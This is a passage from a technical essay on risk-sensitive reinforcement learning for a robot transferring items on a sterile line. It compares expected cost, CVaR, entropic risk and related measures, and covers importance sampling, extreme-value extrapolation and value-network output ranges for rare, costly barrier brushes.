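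With β at 1/400,000 per dollar, the fast path scores $78.73 and the careful path $12.69, as if a brush cost about $687,000. The measure also stays sensitive to frequency over a much wider range than CVaR, since the fast path becomes better only when β exceeds about 2.3 per dollar. Double-precision arithmetic fails long before β gets that high, because it overflows at about e to the power 709, and a $400,000 cost reaches that exponent at a β below 0.002 per dollar.

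Granados and Pacheco address this by training on the logarithm of the exponential values and by normalizing and clipping the updates. In simulated swimming, running and walking tasks, they added random noise to the reward in certain regions. Their method learned to stay out of those regions and outperformed an earlier entropic method on all three tasks. But the noise was frequent and equally likely to raise or lower the reward, so these tests are weak evidence of how the method would handle a loss that happens once in 10,000 episodes. Granados and Pacheco also acknowledge that some instability remains and that β needs tuning for each task.

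Very large losses cause a deeper problem for entropic risk. Suppose again that 1 brush in 400 also costs the plant a $320 million contract. The careful path's expected cost rises to only $13.20, but with the same β its entropic risk is about $312 million per transfer. For the Pareto distribution, the heavy-tailed model of incident bills introduced earlier, entropic risk is infinite for every positive β. It therefore suits losses of limited size, but many institutional costs have no such limit.

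### Why the CVaR of a whole episode depends on the past

Most value functions are trained with a Bellman recursion, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation. This works for expected cost because past costs add the same amount to every option's score. A modified form works for the entropic measure because the exponential of a sum is a product, so past costs multiply every option's score by the same factor.

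CVaR lacks this property, as an addition to the example shows. Suppose a shift begins with a 10% chance of a $1,000 delay. Later, the gripper shows wear. The robot can replace it for $60 or keep it and accept a 10% chance of $500 in rework. The designer wants to minimize CVaR over the worst 20% of shifts.

| After a delay | After no delay | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Change | $560 |
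| Keep | Keep | $750 |
| Change | Keep | $755 |
| Keep | Change | $555 |

The best plan keeps the gripper after a delay and changes it after a normal start, even though the gripper, the prices and the odds are the same in both situations. A delayed shift is already among the worst 20%, so only its average cost matters, and keeping the gripper costs $50 on average while changing it costs $60. After a normal start, changing the gripper avoids adding a $500 loss to the worst 20%. A value function that receives only the current situation cannot represent this plan.

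Bäuerle and Ott solved the problem in 2011 by adding a budget to the state. The budget starts at the threshold t from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and the robot subtracts each cost as it arises. Here the best t is $60, so the budget is −$940 after a delay and still $60 after a normal start. With the budget as an input, the designer can minimize the average overrun using an ordinary recursion, then search for the best starting budget. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that this is enough because a later decision can stay consistent with the original objective only if the robot knows how that decision will affect the distribution of the total.

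Some problems do not need the extra variable. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves this for problems in which the agent only chooses when to stop and the payoff depends on the state and time at that moment. The extra variable would track costs that build up along the way, and these problems have none.

Designers should also check which variable an algorithm adds to the state, because some methods track a changing tail fraction instead of a budget. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that tracking the tail fraction works for evaluating the CVaR of a fixed policy but fails for finding the best policy.

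### Applying CVaR at every step

Applying CVaR afresh at each step to whatever may happen next avoids the budget but can miss the best plan for the whole shift. In the gripper example, keeping the gripper has a CVaR of $250 for the worst 20%, compared with $60 for changing it, so the robot always changes it. Here, that is only $5 worse than the best plan for the whole shift.

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time consistent if, at every stage and after any history, the rest of the policy is still optimal. If the robot recalculates CVaR from scratch after a delay, the $555 plan is not time consistent, because the robot would then choose to change the gripper after all. A step-by-step (or nested) risk measure avoids such reversals by construction, but it does not measure the worst 20% of shifts.

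CVaR can be hard to interpret. Suppose a $400 loss occurs only if two checks both fail, each with a chance of one half. If both results arrive together, CVaR for the worst half is $200. If they arrive one after the other and the designer applies CVaR at each step, which is called nesting, it is $400, although the distribution of losses is identical. In Grand-Clément's reweighting, CVaR over the whole episode can double the chance of the loss only once, from a quarter to a half, while nested CVaR doubles it at each step, from a quarter to certainty. A nested measure at 1% would allow a factor of 100 at every step of a transfer, so policies trained this way are often too cautious.

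Another shortcut is common in distributional reinforcement learning, where the value function predicts the whole distribution of returns. The agent takes the action whose predicted return has the best CVaR. Moghimi and Ku warn that this may not optimize either version, and that its estimates may be too optimistic or too conservative.

### Two methods from 2026

A practical drawback of Bäuerle and Ott's budget is that the learner receives no signal until the episode ends. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) spreads that signal over the episode by charging each increase in the overrun when it happens. In the gripper example, it charges $940 as soon as a delay occurs and another $500 if rework follows. Bäuerle and Ott's formulation charges the full $940 or $1,440 at the end. The totals are the same, so the best policy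 is the same.

The change also fixes a defect. If the learner's value estimates are bounded, as they usually are in practice, the older recursion's only solution is zero everywhere. The new recursion has the correct solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point.

Muni and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated map, where a robot sometimes slipped in an unintended direction. Each move had a cost of 1 and entering a crater had a cost of 10. One training run covered 5,000 budget levels and therefore every tail fraction. As the tail fraction shrank, the robot switched to a longer route and entered fewer craters. For small tail fractions, the robot's CVaR was better than that of a policy trained to minimize expected cost. The learning algorithm's results closely matched a solution calculated from the known map, except at tail fractions of around 0.5 to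 0.6, where the preferred route changes.

This approach would be hard to apply to the sterile line, because even 5,000 evenly spaced budget levels over a range of $400,000 are $80 apart, while the paths differ by $2 of line time. A designer would probably need finer steps near the threshold, or a neural network that takes the budget as a continuous input. Muni and colleagues proposed such a network but did not test it.

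For lines that run without a natural end, the quantity to minimize may instead be the CVaR of the cost of a single operating period after the system has settled into a steady state, as in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Their method learns the VaR, the action values and the policy together from one continuous run. It adjusts the policy more slowly than the VaR estimate so that the estimate can track the changing policy.

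They compared it with an earlier method, RED, on a machine that wears out and costs 15 to replace. Over 30 runs of a million steps, their method ended with the best policy every time, while RED ended with it in 28 runs with one kind of random cost and 29 with another. The starting values favored the best policy, so these runs mostly measured how rarely each method moved away from it. With different settings and starting values, both methods succeeded in every run. In a second test, on energy storage, their method found the best policy in all 30 runs if it explored for long enough first. But that policy also had the lowest average cost, so the test could not show any benefit from using CVaR.

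Both tests used the worst 10% of periods. A brush that happens once in 10,000 transfers is much rarer, and estimating CVaR for events that rare takes far more data. Wang, Cao and colleagues point out that the long-run measure also gives the same score to ten bad periods in a row as to ten spread over a year. A regulator might well order a production stop after ten in a row but not after ten spread out.

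### No risk measure recovers an omitted cost

A cautious risk measure won't make up for an incomplete objective, and the proof is short.

Let R be the recorded cost of a transfer, which enters the return, and U the omitted cost. A risk measure ρ turns R into a single number, ρ(R). U is not an input, so changing it cannot affect the result.

On the sterile line with a time-only objective, R is $10 for every fast transfer and $12 for every careful one, whether or not the gripper touches the barrier. Grand-Clément lists translation invariance among the standard properties of risk measures. In terms of cost, it means that adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk. Since the careful path's recorded cost is always $2 higher,

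ρ(R_careful) = ρ(R_fast) + 2.

The fast path is therefore exactly $2 cheaper under expected cost, VaR, CVaR and the entropic measure, with any tail fraction or β. If line times vary, another standard property, monotonicity, gives a similar result. It requires that if one cost is never higher than another, its risk is not higher either. So if the fast path is never slower than the careful path would have been, the careful path cannot have a lower risk under any monotone measure.

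Reweighting the probabilities doesn't help. Even if it multiplies the chance of a brush by 100, the recorded cost of a transfer with a brush is still $10. A limit on recorded brushes doesn't help either, because the recorded count is always zero, which satisfies any limit.

Risk aversion can reduce an omitted cost by accident. If brushes tended to happen on transfers that also ran late, a robot that avoided long delays would brush the barrier less often. On a line where brushes tended to happen on unusually quick transfers, the same caution could make brushes more frequent.

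### Whether to be risk-averse at all

If the prices are right, the simplest position is that expected cost is enough. The strongest argument for it is that differences in average cost add up over many transfers. CVaR for the worst 1% of transfers is lower for the 13-second path, at $17, than for the careful path, at $52. But the 13-second path costs 64 cents more per transfer on average, or $1.28 million a year for a plant that makes 2 million transfers.

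Over a year, the losses largely average out. The careful path averages two brushes a year, and between six and seven in the worst 1% of years. Including line time, the CVaR for the worst 1% of years is about $26.6 million on the careful path and $26.8 million on the 13-second path, so even a manager who cares only about very bad years is better off with the careful path. Applying CVaR to each transfer adds protection that the plant does not need.

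This argument assumes that brushes are independent. A bent guide rail could cause dozens in one night, and those would not average out. A loss large enough to bankrupt the firm would not average out either. A defender of expected cost can reply that the designer should include the cost of bankruptcy in the calculation, which is a good reply provided that someone does include it.

Others hold that caution is reasonable in itself. Muni and colleagues argue that a policy can be optimal on average and still be unacceptable in operation. One of their examples is a car that shortens its average journey by accepting a small chance of a collision. That example depends partly on the size of the collision penalty. If the penalty is too small, raising it would fix the problem. Their other example, a treatment plan that improves average outcomes but harms a minority of patients, is harder to dismiss.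 In an average, gains for some people can cancel losses for others, and setting the right penalty for each loss does not settle whether that is fair. CVaR is a crude tool for fairness too, because it gives the worst outcomes more weight without accounting for who suffers them.

CVaR also behaves oddly when applied to a whole episode. In the gripper example, the robot takes more chances after a delay because the shift has already gone badly. Moghimi and Ku describe the reverse, greater caution after good fortune, and accept it as a feature of the measure. A plant would have trouble defending either behavior to an inspector. Applying CVaR at every step removes the dependence on past costs, but then the score depends on when information arrives. The entropic measure avoids both problems, but it amounts to expected cost with an exponential scale for losses, so it is hardly an alternative to expected-cost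 reasoning.

Risk aversion is better justified as a hedge against errors. Repeating the transfer many times does not correct a wrong price, because the robot makes the same mistake each time. By Grand-Clément's formula, CVaR with a tail fraction of one third covers brush rates up to three times the estimate. On this line, that has the same effect as tripling the price of a brush to $1.2 million. The careful path then scores $13.20 and the 13-second path $13.12, so the hedge changes which path the robot chooses.

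The designer could also have raised the price to $1.2 million directly, which would be easier for other people to check. CVaR is more useful when there are many kinds of rare loss and nobody knows which ones the estimates understate. Its tail fraction should then reflect how large the errors might plausibly be. A fraction of 1% assumes that rates could be wrong by a factor of 100, so it should not be chosen just because it sounds prudent, and a fraction of one millionth makes the robot choose the fast path again.

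Caution can also stop a robot from doing its job. McCarthy and colleagues describe a maze with a short route, where a guard occasionally causes a very high cost, and a longer route with a fixed, acceptable cost. When the guard was rare enough, an existing learner with a limit on CVaR never reached the goal by either route. They attribute this to the learner overestimating the longer route's cost and therefore exploring too cautiously. Their method, which explores more optimistically, found the longer route.

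For most plants, the better starting point is to calculate expected cost using a range of prices for the rare events. This shows which prices the decision depends on, whereas a risk measure can make the same judgment about how much weight to give those events less visible by including it in the choice of tail fraction.

### When each option fits

| Option | Fits when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
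| Expected-cost penalty | The choice holds across the plausible range of prices, and losses average out over many episodes | A wrong price repeats the same mistake every time |
| Limit on the event rate | A regulator, contract or safety rule fixes a level | Events within the limit are free unless they also carry a price |
| VaR, or the chance of staying within a budget | The requirement is itself pass or fail, such as a delivery deadline | The size of an overrun makes no difference |
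| CVaR of a whole episode | A very bad total would threaten the firm, or rare losses may be underestimated | Needs a budget in the state, and loses track of frequency if the tail is too small |
| Mean combined with CVaR | Bad totals matter most, but ordinary costs and frequencies should still count | The designer has to justify the weights |
| CVaR at every step | Later decisions must never reverse the plan | Caution multiplies from step to step |
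| Long-run CVaR | The line runs continuously and the cost of a single bad period matters | Treats clustered and scattered losses alike |
| Entropic risk measure | Losses have a moderate upper limit and the designer wants a recursion without a budget | Extremely large losses dominate or make the result infinite |

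## Training and testing on events that almost never happen

Whatever the objective, the robot has to learn from brushes and the plant has to test for them. Both are hard when brushes are this rare. A test of 2,000 fast transfers takes five and a half hours and has only an 18% chance of including at least one brush.

### What a clean test record shows

If a path has brush rate p, the chance of at least one brush in n independent transfers is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

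n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

It takes about 30,000 transfers on the fast path, or three and a half days of running, and about 3 million on the careful path, or 417 days. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, apply the same formula to a simulated left turn that ends in a crash 1.7 times in a million, and get 1,762,193 episodes.

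The rule of three comes from using this formula in the other direction. Suppose the robot completes n transfers without a brush. A brush rate for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05 would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Any higher rate would make the clean record even less likely, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper limit on the rate.

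After 2,000 clean transfers, the limit on the brush rate is 1 in 667. At that rate, brushes would cost $600 per transfer, so the test rules out very little. The fast path, with its true rate of 1 in 10,000, would pass the test 82% of the time. The limit would have to fall to about 1 in 200,000 to justify taking the fast path, because at that rate saving two seconds stops being worthwhile. Reaching that limit takes 600,000 clean transfers, or 69 days.

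The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same and that someone records every brush. If staff discover only 20% of brushes, the limit becomes 15/n. The count restarts when the gripper or tray design changes. It should not restart after a brush, because a team that dismisses one as a fluke and starts over will report a limit that is too low. With one brush in n transfers, the limit is about 4.7/n.

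Measuring how often an event happens takes much longer than seeing it once. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of episodes needed to estimate an event's probability p with a relative error of ε as (1 − p)/(pε²). For a 10% error, that means about a million fast transfers or 100 million careful ones, and the careful ones would take 38 years. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a Go2, a four-legged robot, fails 3.6 times in 10,000 attempts. At that rate, one failure takes about 2,800 attempts on average, and 100 failures take about 280,000.

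### Importance sampling

A simulator can make brushes much more common, as long as the calculation corrects for it afterward. Suppose trays arrive badly seated in 1 of every 5,000 fast transfers, and half of the transfers with badly seated trays end in a brush. The designer knows from loading records how often trays are badly seated, and wants to use the simulator to estimate how often those transfers end in a brush.

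The designer simulates badly seated trays in 1 of every 5 transfers, so a brush now happens once in 10. Each of these transfers gets an importance weight, which is the real probability of its conditions divided by the simulated one:

weight = (1/5,000) / (1/5) = 1/1,000.

A simulation of 2,000 transfers then contains about 200 brushes. Each counts as a thousandth of a brush, so the estimated rate is 200 × 0.001 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need 2.2 million transfers for the same relative error.

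The same weights work in training. A run of 1,000 ordinary fast transfers usually contains no brush, but a simulated run of that length contains about 100. The weight reduces the cost counted for each brush from $400,000 to $400, so the estimated average brush cost is $40 per transfer, give or take $4. The learner can also keep real brushes in its replay buffer permanently and sample them at any rate, with a matching weight, so it no longer forgets them when old data are removed.

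Without the weights, a learner trained with brushes a thousand times as common on every path would treat those rates as real and wrongly choose the 13-second path.

Corso and colleagues state that an unbiased estimate requires the simulation to give some chance to every failure that could really happen. A simulator that lacks a real cause of failure does not meet this condition. Suppose a third of the brushes come from a loose cable, and the simulator has no cable. The estimated rate settles at 1 in 15,000 instead of the true 1 in 10,000, and more runs narrow the error bar without correcting the estimate. On a path where the cable causes nearly all the brushes, the simulator might give a rate of 1 in 10 million when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Physical tests cannot measure small rates, but they are a useful check for errors this large. If that path were used for 30,000 real transfers, there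 would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one brush.

The method also becomes unstable if the simulation makes a failure rarer than it is in reality. Suppose trays that tilt to the right cause a brush once in 20,000 transfers, but the simulation produces such brushes only once in a million, so each one gets a weight of 50. Most runs of 2,000 transfers will contain none, but a single one will add 2.5 percentage points to a run's estimated brush rate. In extreme cases the variance of the estimate is infinite, as Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*.

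A common safeguard is to draw some of the simulated transfers from the real conditions. If 10% are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to prove limits on a failure rate. But Lorek and colleagues point out that even finite variance does not guarantee a stable estimate from a fixed number of runs.

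### Searching for failures

Adaptive methods use the simulator to find which conditions to make more common, so the designer doesn't have to know them in advance. On the sterile line, the cross-entropy method, one of the oldest, would start by simulating ordinary transfers and selecting the 10% that came closest to the barrier. It would then shift the simulated conditions toward those of the selected transfers and repeat until many transfers ended in contact with the barrier.

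Corso and colleagues extended this idea to disturbances that a learned policy chooses at every step. They tested it on a controller that balances a pendulum but lets it fall in about 2 of every 100,000 episodes. With 50,000 episodes, estimates of that rate from plain sampling were off by about 100% on average, while those from the best versions of their method were off by 10% or 11%.

The pendulum can fall left or right. In the version with continuous disturbances, a single learned search tended to find only one side, and its estimates were about half the true rate. Adding a second search fixed this because each one specialized in a different side. But a designer rarely knows how many distinct ways a system can fail, and the single search's output gave no sign that it had missed one.

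Xu and colleagues had their method control the other car in the left-turn simulation. Its estimate of the crash rate settled after about 1,000 episodes, whereas plain sampling needs 1.76 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. But the estimate was rough. Five runs averaged 2.8 crashes per million episodes, against a true rate of 1.7, and the spread between runs was as large as the average.

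A competing method in the same test produced crashes even more often but estimated their rate at almost zero. Xu and colleagues suspect it concentrated on a few kinds of crash. So the number of failures a search finds is a poor measure of its quality. A search that finds a thousand brushes caused by badly seated trays may have missed every other cause.

Similar methods now work for language-model agents. Yang and colleagues report that, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their estimator was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling with the same amount of computation, in the settings where they could best verify the answer.

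### Why CVaR training discards most of its data

Training for CVaR, the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes, makes the shortage of data worse. The standard approach is a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly from sampled episodes. The learner runs a batch, keeps only that worst fraction, and makes the actions in those episodes less likely. How much it adjusts for each episode depends on how far the episode's return falls below the cutoff for the worst fraction. With a batch of 400 and a fraction of 1%, the learner uses 4 episodes and discards 396.

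On the sterile line, 96% of batches of 400 fast transfers contain no brush. If an untrained policy still mixes the fast and careful paths, the worst 1% of a batch without a brush consists of careful transfers, all with a return of −$12. None of them falls below the edge of the tail, so the adjustment is zero. The result is worse if line times vary slightly, because the learner then makes the slowest careful transfers less likely and moves toward the fast path.

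Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how persistent such a trap can be. Suppose the worst share β of a policy's returns are all identical, and β is larger than the tail fraction q. With batches of N episodes, the chance that the learner escapes within n training steps is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − q)²).

The learner can escape only if so few episodes in a batch have the bottom return that better ones enter the tail. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the chance that a sample strays far from its average, limits how likely this is. In every other batch the adjustment is zero, so the policy and its chance of escaping at the next step stay the same. With q at 5%, β at 25% and batches of 400, the chance of escaping in a million steps is below 1 in 10 million. Larger batches lower the bound. Greenberg and colleagues call this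 "blindness to success", because the learner never uses its good episodes. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the sterile line, where a brush lies below the tied returns, but any batch without a brush behaves the same way.

They demonstrated the effect in a guarded maze like the one described earlier, where the guard is on the short route 20% of the time and deducts an average of 32 points. During standard training on the worst 5% of episodes, the agent took the longer, safe route in up to half of a batch's episodes. None of those episodes fell in the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them. In most training steps, the worst 5% contained only episodes in which the agent wandered until time ran out.

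The remedy starts with a tail fraction of 100%, which is ordinary average-cost training, and shrinks it to the target over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, a cross-entropy sampler makes difficult conditions more common, and importance weights correct for the change. The agent learned the safe route only when both techniques were used. It learned the short, risky route when the tail fraction shrank without the sampler, and it kept overlooking successful strategies when the sampler was used alone.

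In a driving test, a car followed another that drove erratically and occasionally braked hard. The combined method cut the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes (the CVaR) by 28% and avoided the rare accidents that occurred with a learner trained to minimize average cost. Standard CVaR training did worse than that learner, even on CVaR.

Greenberg and colleagues restrict the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for stability. On the sterile line, that limit would raise the weight of 1/1,000 to 1/5, so every simulated brush would count 200 times as much as it should.

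The sampler also needs control over the training conditions. Luo, Pan and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many domains (*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, 2024). They instead combine an average-cost policy, which can learn from every episode, with a second policy that takes over where caution matters. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that this works mainly when the two policies agree in most situations. That is a reasonable assumption for a robot that needs caution only near a barrier.

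*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. With the right cap, the capped problem has the same solution as the original CVaR problem. Both alternatives make better use of the episodes a learner already has, but neither adds a rare event to a batch that has none.

### Extrapolating from large losses to larger ones

Importance sampling needs a simulator and some idea of which conditions to change. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, point out that in complex systems, people may not know which conditions matter. They instead use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate the far tail of a distribution from its moderately large values.

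The method sets a high threshold u and looks at the excess, the amount by which each loss above u exceeds it. For a wide class of distributions, a theorem says that as the threshold rises, the excesses come to follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures how large the excesses typically are, and the shape ξ measures how heavy the tail is. After fitting both, the designer can calculate CVaR for any tail fraction q smaller than the share of losses above u:

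CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], where s = P(loss > u)/q.

Suppose the plant has bills from 200 past brushes, and 20 of those bills exceed $1 million. The worst 1% is only two bills, too few for a reliable average, so the method uses all 20. The table shows the results for a σ of $300,000 and two values of ξ.

| Shape ξ | CVaR, worst 1% of bills | CVaR, worst 0.1% | Predicted chance of a bill over $320 million |
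|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $3.4 million | $8.1 million | 1 in 38 million |
| 0.6 | $5.5 million | $20 million | 1 in 470,000 |

Twenty bills are too few to reliably distinguish these two shapes, and the difference between the answers grows as the method extrapolates further. If the threshold is too low, the Pareto approximation may not hold, and if it is too high, too few bills remain to fit.

The method also works only if the tail is not too heavy. CVaR is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. The simple fitting method that Davar and colleagues describe matches the mean and variance of the excesses, and it requires ξ to be below 1/2. For the two Pareto bills in the earlier pricing example, ξ equals 1/α, which is 0.67 for one and 0.91 for the other, so that fitting method would not be valid for either.

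Davar and colleagues used the CVaR formula in a policy gradient, but their algorithm needed a separate evaluation for every policy parameter, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin removed this obstacle in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (October 2026) by calculating the whole gradient at once. Their version reverts to ordinary CVaR if no threshold passes a statistical test of fit.

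The extreme-value version of CVaR was tested on a simulated trader who has sold a stock option and buys or sells the stock each day to offset what the option may cost. Stock prices in the simulation jumped about once every ten years on average, usually upward. One network trained with ordinary CVaR for the worst 0.1% of outcomes, and the other trained with the extreme-value version.

| Test | Hedging loss | Ordinary CVaR | Extreme-value version |
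|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary price paths | Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| | 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| | Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| 3,000 extreme price paths | Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| | 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| | Maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The advantage on extreme paths persisted across training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. But in a separate training comparison, the two versions ended with similar CVaR, which both were trained to minimize. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the extreme-path results do not show an equal reduction in overall risk. The extreme paths also came from the same simulated market as the training data, so the test measured how well the networks handled rare outcomes in the market they were trained on.

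Extreme value theory can estimate a loss larger than any on record if the same process produces both, but it cannot estimate the chance of a kind of event that nobody has recorded, which matters for institutional costs. Suppose again that 1 brush in 400 costs the plant a $320 million contract. A file of 200 bills has a 61% chance of containing no such loss. The tail fitted to that file would then put the chance of a bill that size at less than 1 in 400,000, which is at least a thousand times too low (see the last column of the first table). Larger discards and longer investigations carry no information about whether a customer will cancel, so the designer has to add that branch to the event tree from another source, such as the contract itself or another firm's experience.

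The costs of individual transfers are even less suitable for extrapolation. They are either about $10 or about $400,000, and the costs of slightly slow transfers can't be used to predict brushes. Clearance is better to extrapolate if the robot can calculate it from its joint positions. Suppose 1 fast transfer in 100 passes within 2 mm of the barrier, and the amount by which the clearance in those transfers falls below 2 mm is exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.43 mm. The implied contact rate is 0.01 × exp(−2/0.43), or about 1 in 10,000. A test of 2,000 transfers would contain about 20 of these near misses, compared with an average of 0.2 brushes. The estimate covers only brushes that develop gradually from small clearances, so it would miss those caused by a cable suddenly coming loose.

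### The range of the value output

Even with enough brushes in the data, a network has to represent a $2 saving and a $400,000 loss in the same output. Suppose the output is categorical, as in π∗0.6, where the network assigns probabilities to 201 bins and the value is their weighted average. Spread evenly over $400,000, the bins would be $2,000 apart. The average can fall between bins, so it can represent a $2 difference, but moving a thousandth of the probability to a neighboring bin changes the average by $2, which is enough to create or erase that difference.

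If the designer spreads the bins over $20 instead, they are 10 cents apart, and the network can easily distinguish small differences in the cost of line time. But any cost above $20 then counts as $20. The fast path's expected cost becomes about $10.00 and the careful path's about $12.00, so the robot takes the fast path.

*Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes the same trade-off and proposes letting the network learn the range. The method smooths each training target into a narrow bell curve, then penalizes wide ranges while requiring the range to cover nearly all of each curve. In 11 simulated control tasks, it matched a fixed range on most and did better on several. Without the penalty, the range grew indefinitely, because a wide enough range puts all the targets in a single bin, which the network can predict perfectly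 while learning nothing.

On the sterile line, a learned range would probably shrink to fit line times during long stretches without a brush. Chang and colleagues' method also learned ranges that were nearly symmetric around zero, which would waste half the bins on a line that has only costs.

Logarithmic compression fits both sizes into one range. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use the function

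symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

Taking the logarithm of one plus the cost turns $10, $12 and $400,010 into 2.40, 2.56 and 12.90. But training a network to predict these numbers by squared error would be a mistake here, because the network would learn the average of the logarithms. For the fast path, that average is about 2.399, which converts back to $10.01 and so leaves out nearly all of the $40 brush cost.

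For rewards and values, Hafner and colleagues avoid this by spacing the bins evenly on the logarithmic scale and having the network average them in the original units. With 201 bins running from 0 to 13 on that scale, the gaps are about 70 cents near $10 and $26,000 near $400,000. If the network predicts the right probability for a brush, the brush adds its full $40 to the average. The size of a training update depends on the predicted probabilities and not on the dollar amounts, so a single brush cannot overwhelm the network. The network still has to learn a probability of 1 in 10,000, which takes either a great deal of data or importance sampling.

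Many designers clip large penalties, and recent evidence supports doing so to stabilize training. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a position and hold it, with a penalty for squared speed. The table shows the longest time each robot held its position in one set of runs.

| Robot | No speed penalty | Full penalty | Penalty with squared speed capped at 4 |
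|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link pendulum | 6.87 s | 0.018 s | 5.72 s |
| Robot arm | 14.58 s | 0.008 s | 9.46 s |

The cap also cut the value function's squared error on the pendulum from about 26 million to about 1,000. Without it, a few very fast movements dominated the error. Averages over five runs showed the same benefit. But both robots held their positions longest with no speed penalty, so these tasks did not need the penalty that the cap limited.

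On the sterile line, the objective exists because of the large penalty. Clipping that penalty at C dollars has the same effect as pricing a brush at C, so any cap below the break-even price of about $20,200 makes the robot take the fast path. A cap of $50,000, with bins spaced $250 apart, would preserve the choice between the fast and careful paths. But it would hide any later increase in the price of a brush, including one large enough to justify the 13-second path.

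The most practical solution is usually to give the network separate outputs, which builds on the earlier split between the chance of a brush and its price. One output predicts line time, with bins 10 cents apart, and the other predicts the probability of a brush:

expected cost = line time + P(brush) × price.

Adding them introduces no error, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The price never enters the training targets, so it cannot destabilize training. For CVaR, the designer would also need to know how the two costs vary together.

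| Output | Gap between bins near $10 | Treatment of a brush | Path it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even bins up to $400,000 | $2,000 | Full cost | Careful, if the probabilities are very precise |
| Even bins up to $20 | 10 cents | Clipped to $20 | Fast |
| Average of logarithms | No bins | Almost disappears | Fast |
| Logarithmic bins, averaged in dollars | About 70 cents | Full cost | Careful, if the network learns the rare probability |
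| Separate outputs | 10 cents, for time | Own probability, full price | Careful, if the network learns the rare probability |

With separate outputs, designers can also see how accurate the rare prediction has to be. The careful path's rate is 1 in 1,000,000, so the robot makes the right choice as long as its estimate for the fast path is above about 6 in 1,000,000. The fast path's true rate is more than 16 times that threshold, so a rough estimate from a simulator is good enough if the simulator includes the main causes.

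## Turning documents into rewards, constraints and rules

If the network predicts line time and the probability of a brush separately, someone still has to decide how heavily a brush should count against line time. Most of what determines that weight is in documents written for human readers.

### What documents and logs contain

| Source | Usually contains | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedure | Forbidden actions, the zones they apply to, reporting duties | What a breach costs, and how often breaches happen |
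| Incident report | Causes, consequences and bills of one event | The transfers in which nothing happened |
| Contract | Damages, grounds for termination, permitted event rates | The chance that the customer enforces them |
| Regulation | Limits, deadlines, maximum penalties | The chance of an inspection or a production stop |
| Sensor log | Number of transfers, times, positions, forces | Zone class, batch status and costs |

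Documents tend to record how severe an event is and why, and logs record how often it happens. Calculating an expected cost requires both. For example, California's utilities commission charged Cruise $7,500 a day for withholding details, which no sensor on its car could have measured. The rate at which the car misjudged collisions would have to come from logs, because no regulation contains it.

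Incident reports can supply one kind of frequency, how often each consequence follows a brush, and they do so fairly well even when some reports are missing. Suppose staff report every brush that leads to a discard or a recall, but only half of the brushes after which they keep the batch. In the earlier event tree, kept batches would then make up 11% of the reports instead of 20%, and the average bill would be about $439,000 instead of $400,000, an error too small to change any choice on the line.

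### Why event rates should not come from text

The same file is useless for estimating how often brushes happen, because hardly anyone writes about a clean transfer. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, credit Gordon and Van Durme with finding that how often texts report an event is not a robust guide to how often it occurs, a distortion called reporting bias.

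Its size is easy to work out for the sterile line. Let p be the true brush rate, r the chance that a brush gets a write-up, and s the chance that a clean transfer does. Then

share of write-ups that describe a brush = pr / (pr + (1 − p)s).

Suppose staff write up every brush but only one in 1,000 clean transfers, for routine audits. Brushes then make up 9.1% of the write-ups for the fast path, about 900 times their true rate.

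| Path | True brush rate | Share of write-ups | Expected cost, true rate | Expected cost, rate from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% | $50.00 | $36,377 |
| Careful | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $12.40 | $412 |
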